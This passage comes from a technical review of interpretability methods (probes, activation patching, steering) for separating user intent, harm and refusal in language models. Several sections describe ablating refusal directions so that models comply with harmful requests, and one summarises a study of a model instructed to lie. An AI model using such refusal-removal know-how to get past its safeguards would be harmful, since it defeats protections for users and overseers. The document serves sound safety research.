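To help separate intent from harmfulness, the experimenter could ask the model "Could a full answer cause harm?" about one group of prompts and "Does this user want to hurt someone?" about another. If a direction moves the answers to both questions equally, it doesn't distinguish harm from intent. A direction for intent should mainly affect answers to the second question.

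### More than one direction for refusal

Refusal doesn't depend only on the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, so showing that a candidate intent direction is at right angles to it isn't enough to rule out refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging. They started with a random direction and adjusted it in small steps towards three goals: removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

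They then extended the search to whole regions. A concept cone contains every direction of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and at least one of them above 0

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another. In a two-dimensional cone, b₁ controls refusal, b₂ controls refusal, and so does any mixture of the two. The coefficients can't be negative, because subtracting b₂ would weaken the effect of b₁. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the samples had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

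Like Park and colleagues, they found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the ordinary difference in means and removed it from the activations. In later layers, the activations then pointed less strongly along the difference in means, because each layer transforms what it receives and can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer,

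- removing u leaves cos(x, v) unchanged, and
- removing v leaves cos(x, u) unchanged.

Several refusal directions approximately met this standard, although each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together prevented refusals more often than removing the difference in means.

The search may exaggerate how varied refusal is, because an optimiser can find a direction that changes the output even if the model rarely uses it. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by showing that adding suitable text to a prompt could reduce activity along one of the independent directions, so the input can at least affect that direction. However, they trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they admit may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

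A candidate for intent shouldn't have to be independent of refusal in this sense. If a model refuses because it has recognised a malicious purpose, removing the representation of that purpose ought to weaken the refusal. But suppressing refusal at the last template token shouldn't change what the model has already computed about the purpose at the end of the request. A candidate that affects refusal could therefore still represent intent, but it also needs effects that a refusal direction wouldn't have, such as changing the model's answer to a question about what the user wants.

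### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 categories of request that models decline. These included harmful requests, requests that need abilities a model lacks, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they took the difference in means between at least 32 of its prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.

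In Gemma 2 9B, most cosines between the 11 directions were from 0.4 to 0.6. But nearly all the categories used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5 between the directions for unrelated categories. The overlap is therefore poor evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. The directions did form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and missing information.

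When Joad and colleagues added any one of the directions to Gemma's activations, the model refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. They describe this as a single control knob. But any two directions will look alike when added strongly enough to make a model refuse nearly everything, and they note that the directions' effects differ more at moderate strengths. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect at the chosen strength. The style of the refusals also varied between directions. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stating that the model was an AI without experiences.

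Removing a direction revealed larger differences. For ten of the 11 directions in Gemma, removal turned at most 4% of refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 81%, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of a shared core. This was the best result from several ways of mixing the prompts. Across the three models, directions from simple mixtures that took prompts from each category in turn averaged between 27% and 46%. So the categories probably share something, but less than the 81% figure suggests.

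The categories also differ in topic. Joad and colleagues labelled the topic of every prompt and found that each category covered many topics, and that politics and law came up in all 11. This makes it less likely that the directions represent topics, but a category can cover many topics and still favour some of them. The researchers therefore tested this more directly on Gemma. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction to keep each prompt's topic but invite another kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction, added it while Gemma read 50 harmful requests, and counted the refusals that gave the intended reason.

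| Rewriting | Intended reason for refusing | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to missing ability | Ability or identity | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to missing information | Missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported medium | Ability or identity | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing ability to safety | Safety | 26 | 31 |
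| Unsupported medium to safety | Safety | 26 | 30 |

In one example, Gemma normally refused to explain human taxidermy, saying it is illegal. With the new direction, it said that as an AI it couldn't perform taxidermy.

Joad and colleagues conclude that their directions mainly track the reason for refusing rather than the topic. The first row supports this, but the other five give much weaker evidence. Three of the rewritings increased safety refusals by only four to seven out of 50, and two had no useful effect. Joad and colleagues suggest that an obviously harmful request still draws a safety refusal however it is phrased, so rewriting alone can't produce every other reason for refusing. The "before" column shows Gemma without any steering, so it would have been better to compare the original and rewritten directions at the same strength. Even so, the test's design is right for studying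 intent, because it holds the topic fixed, changes one property, and checks whether the direction's effect changes with it.

### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

Refusals unrelated to harm are useful because they vary f without changing h. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* includes such refusals in 213 sets of four requests. Each set contains one request that a model should decline because it can't know the answer, one that it should decline for safety, and, for each of these, a closely matched control that it should answer. In the template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", for instance, the target could be an invented person, a real private individual or a public office.

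Subtracting each control from its partner gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. Only the safety requests are harmful, so most of what the two directions share can't be harm. The shared part could be refusal, or something that leads to refusal, such as a representation that the request has a problem.

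The study also reports that each direction has a shared part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a separate part of length 0.32 to 0.39. This sounds like further evidence, but the lengths follow from the cosine. If two directions of length 1 have cosine c, the part of each along the line halfway between them has length

√((1 + c)/2)

and the remainder has length √((1 − c)/2). Cosines of 0.70 and 0.79 give exactly the reported ranges.

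The probes transferred less symmetrically. A probe trained on the safety requests and their controls classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge requests and their controls correctly, while a probe trained on the knowledge requests was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety ones. This is possibly because the knowledge requests contain invented names. A probe can learn to detect those names, which doesn't help it classify the safety requests.

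In the last few layers, the two directions separated further. The part they shared favoured words such as "sorry", and the part that differed contrasted words about law and privacy with words about what is currently known. The study describes this as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then works out its grounds. That order would be surprising if the grounds caused the refusal. But the study examines only the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found signals of the model's behaviour more than of its judgement of harm. The late signal may just reflect the model preparing its explanation.

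In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons a model might not answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. They made matched pairs by changing one or two phrases in a template. For example, a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* becomes ambiguous without the year, because more than one film has that name. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly with the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B.

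The directions from these pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions of the same length from separately collected datasets. The pairs for human values share only a sentence frame. One pair consists of requests for tutorials on picking a front-door lock and on drafting a weekly meal plan, so both the action and the topic change. The result therefore need not conflict with Petrov, who found that topic-matched contrasts had no effect on refusal. The tests also favoured the matched directions by using new pairs built the same way.

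Itai and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and human values, each taken at the layer where it worked best. The study of knowledge and safety refusals found at least 0.70 for a very similar comparison. Differences in the models, layers and request pairs may each explain part of the gap. If the topic changes within the pairs for one direction but not the other, the first direction also includes a topic component, which lowers the cosine between them. A claim that two kinds of refusal are nearly separate, or nearly the same, therefore depends on how the requests were written.

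A low cosine didn't prevent side effects either. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the human-values direction, the model stopped admitting that it didn't know a fictional film character and invented an actress who had played her. Subtracting the ambiguity direction, by contrast, hardly affected refusals of harmful requests.

### How harmless phrases come to trigger refusal

Developers often train models to refuse by showing them harmful requests followed by refusals. Each request also contains harmless material, which the model can learn to refuse too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied this by removing the harmful content from training requests. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely.

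They trained a version of Llama 3 8B that normally refuses very little on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary Alpaca instructions paired with answers. Training raised its refusal rate on the harmless versions from 3.6% to 71.4%. The trained model also refused 45.4% of looser paraphrases that dropped details such as the cabinet. When the training data contained only refusals, these rates rose to 100% and 96.4%, but a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

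This second explanation is hard to rule out even with Alpaca in the training data. In a related experiment that also used Alpaca, the same model refused 95.8% of school maths problems, which have little in common with burglary. The best evidence for specific triggers comes from the remedy, in which Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca instructions with 248 harmless requests based on the triggers. Refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, and refusals of a difficult set of alarming but harmless prompts fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. However, the model's compliance with harmful requests in one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

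Xue and colleagues also compared activations at the final token. The ordinary requests that a trained model refused were more similar to the triggers than the ones it answered were. They conclude that the triggers act as anchors for refusal. But the model also refused nearly all the triggers. If activations near the end of the prompt group by behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues found, any two refused requests will look similar there, whatever the reason for refusing them.

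A model may refuse the harmless request in a matched pair because of a phrase it shares with the harmful one. Such a pair is worth keeping because the model refuses both requests even though their purposes differ, which is rare in ordinary data.

### Requests that separate intent, harm and refusal

Ordinary matched pairs compare a harmless request from someone who means well with a harmful request from someone who doesn't. To separate intent from harm, one also needs the two mixed cases, a malicious person who asks for something harmless and a well-meaning person who asks for something dangerous. Crossing two openings with two questions produces all four:

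| Request | Expressed intent | Harm from a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| I want to do my flatmate a favour. How do I clean our bathroom with vinegar and water? | Kind | Low |
| I want to do my flatmate a favour. How do I clean our bathroom with bleach and ammonia? | Kind | High |
| I want to make my flatmate ill. How do I clean our bathroom with vinegar and water? | Malicious | Low |
| I want to make my flatmate ill. How do I clean our bathroom with bleach and ammonia? | Malicious | High |

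The mixed cases are the most informative. A detector of intent should give the malicious user with vinegar a higher score than the kind user with bleach and ammonia, and a detector of harmful actions should do the opposite. Suppose that a probe's average scores for the four rows are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Then

intent effect = ((0.7 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.65

harm effect = ((0.2 − 0.1) + (0.9 − 0.7)) / 2 = 0.15

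This probe responds mostly to the opening sentence. It could still be responding to the word "ill", so the controls on wording from earlier sections also apply here.

Before fitting a probe, the experimenter can ask the model whether the user wants to hurt someone and whether a full answer could cause harm. The answers should be no and yes for the kind user with bleach and ammonia, and yes and no for the malicious user with vinegar.

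Refusal is more difficult, because an experimenter can write an intent into a request but can only observe whether the model refuses. If the model refuses both malicious requests and answers both kind ones, the intent effect of 0.65 could equally be a refusal effect. This may well happen, since some policies tell a model to refuse anyone who announces a wish to do harm. Three kinds of comparison can break the link:

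- The kind user can ask "Where did I leave the vinegar?" The model has to decline, since it can't know, but the request is neither harmful nor malicious.
- A version of the model that someone has trained to refuse less will answer more of the malicious requests. The probe needs refitting for that version, because further training can rotate directions.
- Different wordings of the same malicious request may lead the model to refuse in some cases and answer in others.

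With enough requests of each kind, one can fit

s = b₀ + b₁I + b₂H + b₃R

where s is the score from the probe, and I, H and R are each 1 or 0 for malicious intent, a harmful action and a refusal. The coefficient b₁ estimates how much the score rises with malicious intent when harm and refusal stay the same. The calculation fails if any of the three can be predicted exactly from the other two, which is the problem with the data behind the original refusal direction.

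The estimate can also be too low, because it compares only requests that the model answers, and the malicious requests it answers are often ones it failed to recognise as malicious. If b₁ is still clearly above zero, refusal is unlikely to explain the probe's success. If b₁ is close to zero, the probe may have been detecting refusal, or the model may have answered only the malicious requests whose intent it missed.

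## Swapping activations between the two requests

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the paired request.

### The procedure

Take two of the neighbour requests, "I want to annoy my neighbour. How do I make a chilli sauce hotter?" and the same request with "please" instead of "annoy". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model, which come first in this list:

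1. Run the unkind request and save its activations. This run is the donor.
2. Run the kind request and record the output. This run is the recipient.
3. Run the kind request again, but overwrite one activation, such as the one for the final token at layer 10, with its counterpart from the donor. All later layers then work from the new value.
4. Compare the output with those of the two ordinary runs.
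5. Repeat for other tokens and layers, and then for smaller components such as single attention heads.
6. Exchange the two requests and do it all again.

For requests of 20 tokens, sweeping every layer and token position of Llama 3.1 8B takes 640 patched runs per pair in each direction, and the model also has 1,024 attention heads that could be patched. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with whole residual-stream activations and moving to smaller components later. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimate can have the wrong sign, as Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) warn in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, so it is only useful for choosing what to test with actual patching.

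### Scoring a patch

Before it chooses a token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A simple refusal score is the logit of a word that often begins refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the logit of one that often begins answers, such as "Sure". Suppose this score is 4 for a harmful request, −2 for its harmless partner, and 1 when the harmless run contains one activation from the harmful run. The normalised effect is

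effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 means the patched run scored the same as the donor. A negative effect means the patch moved the score away from the donor's.

Averaging this ratio over pairs can badly distort the result when some pairs have small gaps. If two requests score only 0.1 apart and a patch moves the score by 0.3, that pair contributes an effect of 3. It is safer to divide the average change by the average gap, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

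Logits are also safer than probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda found that researchers who measure probabilities can miss components that work against an answer. In one of their tasks, the model had to complete a sentence with the right name. That name had a probability of only 0.03 in the recipient run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Using probabilities, they detected only one of the two attention heads they knew worked against the right name.

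A patch can change the difference between two logits just by damaging the model. If a patch scrambles the harmless run so much that "Sorry" and "Sure" become equally likely, the refusal score rises from −2 to 0, an effect of 0.33. Checking the two logits separately and reading some of the replies will usually reveal the damage.

### Why matching matters here

Patching can only reveal components that respond to a difference between the two requests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds where it stores the language. If the donor request is for a bomb and the recipient request is for a bread recipe, a large effect could come from the topic, the action or the purpose, whereas the requests in the neighbour pair differ by only one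 word.

A matched partner also keeps the model in a normal state. To make the second prompt, Zhang and Nanda either replaced a key word with a similar one or added random noise to that word's initial activation. In GPT-2, the heads that copy the right name normally put 58% of their attention on it. With noise, they put 26% on one of the two names and 21% on the other. Restoring one group of earlier heads fully recovered the answer after a word replacement (an effect of 1.04) but only half recovered it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with others that have the same number of tokens.

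The two requests should have the same number of tokens so that each activation has a counterpart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, compares the two versions of a prompt token by token and excludes any pair whose lengths differ. It then patches the changed and unchanged positions in separate runs, a practice worth copying. A tokeniser may well split "irritate" into more pieces than "please", so it is best to check the tokens before choosing the verbs.

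If the two requests cannot be made the same length, researchers can align them from the end, provided that both end with the same question. But an activation can depend on its token's position in the text, so they also need to patch between two control requests that have the same purpose and differ in length by the same amount. Any effect of patching between the control requests comes from the misalignment or the wording.

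### Patching the changed words

Some patches have a large effect whatever the model represents. If the experimenter overwrites "please" with "annoy" before the first layer, the recipient run becomes identical to the donor run, and the effect is exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing every position of a layer also gives an effect of exactly 1, because the later layers then receive what they received in the donor run. In their example, two film reviews differ in two words, and patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the model's answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Results like these show that the input affects the answer, which was already clear because the two inputs gave different answers.

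*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows how much the choice of which token to patch can matter. It tests whether models choose a rhyme before they write the line that needs it. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "bliss". When the experimenters replaced that word's activation with the one for "joy", the model ended the next line with "toy". The printed examples use layers 0 to 2, where an activation contains little more than the word itself, so this patch is close to retyping the word. Patching the line break after the word is more informative, because the token is the same in both versions and its activation can differ only if it carries information from earlier tokens. That patch had no measurable effect in any of six Qwen3 models, although patching the last word had a clear effect in the four largest.

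In the neighbour requests, the tokens worth patching are therefore those after "annoy". At any given layer, the effect of patching the changed word and the effect of patching everything after it should add up to roughly 1. In the early layers, nearly all of the effect will be at the word. If most of it has moved to the full stop or the question by layer 12, the model has carried information from the word forward to later tokens. That information could be about the unkind purpose or just the word's unpleasant tone, so patching needs the control edits too.

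### Two directions and hidden backups

Putting an activation from the unkind run into the kind run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the response to the unkind request. Replacing it in the unkind run with the activation from the kind run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests often give different results, and they use simple logic gates to explain why.

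Suppose a model refuses only if component A registers a malicious purpose and component B registers a dangerous action. If the donor is a malicious request for a bomb and the recipient is a friendly request for bread, inserting A's activation alone doesn't cause a refusal, because B still registers a safe action. Pairs that share a task have the further advantage of avoiding this problem. If both requests are for the same dangerous thing, B is active in both runs, so swapping A's activation changes the result in either direction.

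Suppose instead that either A or another component, C, is enough to cause a refusal. Inserting A into the harmless run then causes a refusal, but removing A from the harmful run changes nothing, because C is still active. An experimenter who only tested removal would conclude that A is irrelevant.

Some components stay inactive until another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing the contribution of an attention head that normally adds 2 to the refusal score would lower the score by only 0.6, which would understate the head's normal effect.

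### What a refusal score locates

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used patching to trace part of the route from a harmful word to a refusal. They wrote 51 pairs of equal-length requests that differ in one word, such as asking how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They looked first for "harmful detection heads", which attend more to the changed word when it is harmful, and then for "refusal heads", whose output during the reply points along the average difference between refusals and helpful answers.

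They swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two runs and measured how much the refusal heads then contributed to refusal. The table gives the share of the gap between the harmful and neutral runs that each swap explained.

| Model | Neutral output into harmful run | Harmful output into neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
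| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads clearly influence the refusal heads. Since nothing else changed, a common cause earlier in the model can't explain the result. Adding the harmful signal had more effect than removing it, as one would expect if other components can also activate the refusal heads. Chu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's route may be more spread out or may partly bypass the detection heads.

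They describe these heads as identifying harmful intent, but their pairs can't show that. Changing "model" to "bomb" changes the topic and the requested object, and neither request states a purpose. The heads might carry the word "bomb", a general sense of danger or a guess about the user. Chu and colleagues found that the heads respond less to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Llama 2, the signal averaged 0.017 for those prompts and 0.065 for harmful ones. This suggests that the heads don't simply detect alarming words, but the two sets of prompts differ in what users ask for as well as why they ask.

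The measured output was also internal, and an internal effect may not change the reply. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) swapped single attention heads between sensitive prompts and matched controls, at the positions the two prompts shared. Frank measured the probability the model assigned to the answer it would give to the control. In three models, the strongest candidate head explained 1.1% to 8.5% of the gap in the necessity test and 0.3% to 3.3% in the sufficiency test. Frank then had people label 33 replies per condition from one of these models, Phi-4-mini. The unaltered model refused all 33 times. It still refused 32 times after an intervention on its strongest head, but only 8 times after an intervention on ten heads in several layers. Someone who patches heads one at a time could easily miss a mechanism like this.

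The location of the mechanism also depends on training. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. The first trained each model to imitate example replies, the second added written reasoning before each decision, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts, using a normalised refusal score like the one above.

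The components with the largest effects differed even between versions of the same base model. In the Llama trained by imitation, the main component was an attention head in layer 30 that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. In the version trained with reasoning, it was the feed-forward block in layer 31, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, with an effect of +0.90. In the version trained with ORPO, the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. Results from one version therefore can't be relied on to identify the main components in a differently trained one.

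In all three models the effects peaked in late layers, regardless of training. This doesn't show that the models detect harm late. Replacing the last layer's activation at the last token has the same effect as replacing the whole request, so if the patches include that token, the effect has to approach 1 towards the end. The prompts were also the unmatched ones used to find the original refusal direction. The outputs were somewhat unstable too. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma version twice with the same settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

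All three studies measured refusal, or something close to it, so they found components that drive refusal, whether these respond to a word, a topic, a danger or a purpose.

### Asking the model about the user

A better output to measure in a study of intent is the model's answer to a question about the user. One can append "Does this user want to upset someone? Answer A for yes or B for no" to both requests and take the logit of A minus the logit of B. Half the prompts should swap the letters, so that A means no and B means yes, as in a lettered version of the reply inversion task.

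The patch should cover only tokens of the request, not those of the added question, where the model may already have computed its answer. But a model can attend to earlier words while it answers, so if the experimenter patches only the full stop after "I want to please my neighbour", the model can still use the word "please". A small effect at one token is therefore weak evidence that the token carries no information about purpose. Patching all the tokens after the changed word at once gives a fairer test.

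Asking the model about the user may prompt it to work out a purpose that it would otherwise have ignored. Researchers who find a component this way should also patch it without asking the question, to see whether the ordinary reply changes, for instance by gaining or losing a warning.

### An early example from instructed lying

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had already patched activations between contrasting instructions in *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They told Llama 2 70B either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true. When told to lie, it was right only 2% of the time, so it must have been able to tell which answers were true. They then copied the outputs of attention heads at the last 25 tokens from the honest run into the lying run. Patching layers 19 to 23 together raised accuracy to 63%.

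They then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 heads in those layers made any difference. Patching just these raised the lying model's accuracy on scientific facts to 83%. Patching in the opposite direction cut the honest model's accuracy from 96% to about 20%. They chose the heads using 50 statements about science, but patching them also had some effect on other topics. The patched lying model was right 64% to 72% of the time about cities, companies and animals. For inventions and chemical elements, its accuracy stayed below 50%, which is no better than guessing.

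The five-layer result calls for some caution because Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring layers together could produce a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. They recommend trying single layers first.

A bigger problem is that the patch may have carried the answer instead of honesty. The honest and lying runs concerned the same statement, so the activations at the honest run's last tokens may already have held the answer "true". Copying them would correct the lying run's answer without making the model any more honest. An honest run on a different statement would be a better donor. If the donor statement is true and the recipient statement is false, the model should call the recipient statement false if the patch carries honesty and true if it carries the answer.

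### Moving a purpose to another topic

To distinguish intent from topic, researchers can patch an activation from an unkind request on one topic (the donor) into a kind request on another (the recipient). If the activation represents intent, the model should treat the recipient as unkind while still answering its original question.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate the attributes a model represents, gives two scores for interventions on a feature. "Cause" measures whether the intervention changes the attribute that the feature is supposed to encode, and "Isolate" measures whether it leaves other attributes unchanged. *RAVEL* adds that a model may not keep two attributes fully separate, in which case no feature will get perfect scores on both measures, and that this would itself be a finding.

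Patching across topics is informative only at tokens that follow both the purpose and the topic, such as the last token of the question. In the neighbour requests the purpose comes first, so the opening "I want to annoy my neighbour" has the same activations whether chilli sauce or balloons come next. Patching those activations across topics is therefore the same as patching them within one topic.

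At those tokens a whole activation will probably carry the topic too. The experimenter can instead replace only the part along a candidate intent direction v of length 1:

x′ = x + ((a − x) · v)v

Here x is the recipient's activation and a is the donor's. The direction should come from pairs on other topics, so that it cannot encode either topic in the test.

Suppose the donor is a request to annoy a neighbour with chilli sauce, and the recipient is a request to please a neighbour with balloons. The scores come from two questions, whether the user wants to upset someone and whether the request is about sauce or balloons.

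| Run | Purpose score (higher is unkind) | Topic score (higher is balloons) |
|---|---|---|
| Please, balloons | −3 | 5 |
| Annoy, balloons | 3 | 5 |
| Annoy, chilli sauce | 3 | −5 |
| Please, balloons, with a patch from annoy, chilli sauce | 1.5 | 4 |
| Please, balloons, with a patch from please, chilli sauce | −2.8 | 4 |

The first patch moves the purpose score by 4.5 out of 6, an effect of 0.75, and the topic score by 1 out of 10, an effect of 0.1. The second patch, the essential control, brings in the same new topic without the unkind purpose, and the purpose score hardly moves. A donor request in which the user wants to "delight" the neighbour should give about the same result as the second patch. If the direction represents the user's own purpose, a donor request in which the neighbour wants to annoy the user should as well.

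Several other outcomes are possible:

- If both donors make the balloon request look unkind, the cause is the foreign activation, not the purpose.
- If the model begins to explain chilli sauce, the patch has carried the topic.
- If the refusal score rises but the purpose score doesn't, the direction belongs to refusal or to danger in general.
- If patches work within each topic but not between topics, the model may represent unkind uses of sauce and unkind uses of balloons separately.

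The four questions in the crossed design allow 12 ordered pairs of different topics, and the result should hold for most of them. It should also hold for the ordinary reply. For example, the patched model might still explain how to fill a room with balloons but suggest checking with the neighbour first.

None of the studies described above contains a test of this kind for a user's purpose.

### When a part does more than the whole

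Patching along a single direction can produce an effect that the model would never produce on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They consider two directions at right angles, one that differs between the two prompts but that later layers don't use, and another that can change the output but has the same value for both prompts. A direction halfway between them appears to both encode the difference and control the output, although neither of the original two does both.

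Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers use only the second. The unkind request gives (4, 0) and the kind one gives (0, 0). Copying the whole unkind activation into the kind run gives (4, 0), and the output doesn't change because the second number is still 0. Patching only along the direction halfway between the two axes, v = (0.71, 0.71), gives (2, 2). The second number is now 2, so the output changes, even though the request's purpose never affected that number in an ordinary run.

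Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a feed-forward block that contributed almost nothing to the task. They trained a direction in its activations that nevertheless appeared to control the model's answer. Feed-forward blocks are especially prone to this problem because many directions in their internal activations have no effect on their output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it.

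Tanyel and Ayvaz show that patching the residual stream can also produce inflated effects. They studied distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the donor's answer. In a small Qwen model, patching one such direction just before the output shifted the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Elsewhere in the networks, trained directions had larger effects than the whole activation at most of the places they tested, including some where the whole activation had no significant effect.

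Their explanation is that the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-number example, the part along v contributes (2, 2) and the remainder contributes (2, −2), for a total of (4, 0). A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards ever larger effects will favour such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

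Anyone who patches along an intent direction should therefore also patch the whole activation at the same token and layer, using a donor on the same topic. If the whole activation has an effect of 0.6 on the purpose score and the direction has an effect of 0.5, the direction plausibly accounts for most of what the model uses there. If the whole activation's effect is 0.1 and the direction's is 0.9, most of the direction's effect comes from the intervention itself. A difference in means is less prone to this problem than a trained direction, because nobody adjusts it to enlarge the effect. As with probes, the experimenter should still choose the token and layer on separate pairs, because keeping the largest of hundreds of effects would also inflate the result.

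## Steering along a candidate intent direction

Steering needs only a direction and a strength, whereas patching needs values from a donor request. Researchers can therefore steer a model on a request that leaves the user's purpose open, then check which purpose the model attributes to the user. Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causality test for probes, and several studies from 2026 found directions that probes can read accurately but that fail this test.

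### The operation

Steering adds αv to an activation h, so that h′ = h + αv. Here v has length 1, and a negative strength α pushes the other way. The alternative is to set the activation's value along v to a chosen number a:

h′ = h + (a − h · v)v

Suppose kind requests usually have a value of 1 along v, ambiguous requests 3 and unkind requests 5. Adding 2 moves them to 3, 5 and 7, and the model may never produce a 7 on its own. Setting the value to 5 instead gives all three the value typical of unkind requests. Setting the value is the same as patching along a direction, except that it uses a typical value instead of a donor's.

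The target value should come from data. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes a version that uses the average of the negative examples instead of zero. In the example above, even the kind requests have values above zero, so setting a request's value to zero would not make it neutral.

Adding a large vector usually makes the activation longer, which can disturb later layers regardless of what v represents. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes COAST, which avoids this by setting the angle between the activation and the direction while leaving the activation's length unchanged.

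The same steering strength α can be small in one model and large in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of about 1,577 in Qwen3 1.7B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the steered layers. A strength of 10 is less than 1% of that length in Qwen and more than a quarter in Llama. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets strengths as multiples of the average length. For an intent direction, a more natural unit is the usual gap between kind and unkind requests along v. In the example, that gap is 4. If steering has no effect until α reaches 40, ten times the gap, the result is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary requests.

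*They Infer What You Meant* shows the same gap that Sadeghi and Becker found between good layers for a probe and good layers for steering. A probe on Qwen2.5 3B was perfect at layer 24 of 36, but steering had almost no effect there and only worked from about layer 28. Both the layer and the steering strength need to be chosen on separate pairs.

The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, gave models a text that described one box as blue and another as green, then asked for the first box's colour. They estimated that steering towards "green" at the earlier word "green" would affect the answer 3.2 times as much as steering at the final token. It makes sense to steer only the request's tokens when testing for purpose, because steering every token of the reply, as many studies do, can promote particular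 words directly without changing what the model has inferred about the user.

### What an intent direction should do

In the request "I want to surprise my neighbour. How do I fill a room with balloons?", the surprise could be a birthday treat or a nuisance. If v represents the user's purpose, steering the model along v towards the unkind side should make it say that the user wants to upset the neighbour. The model should still say that the request is about balloons.

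*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, measures steerability by how closely steering reproduces the effect of actually changing the input. Matched pairs allow this comparison because the experimenter can replace "surprise" with "annoy". Suppose the model's purpose score, where higher means more unkind, is −1 for "surprise", 3 for "annoy" and 2 for "surprise" with steering. Steering has then reproduced (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)), or 75%, of the real change.

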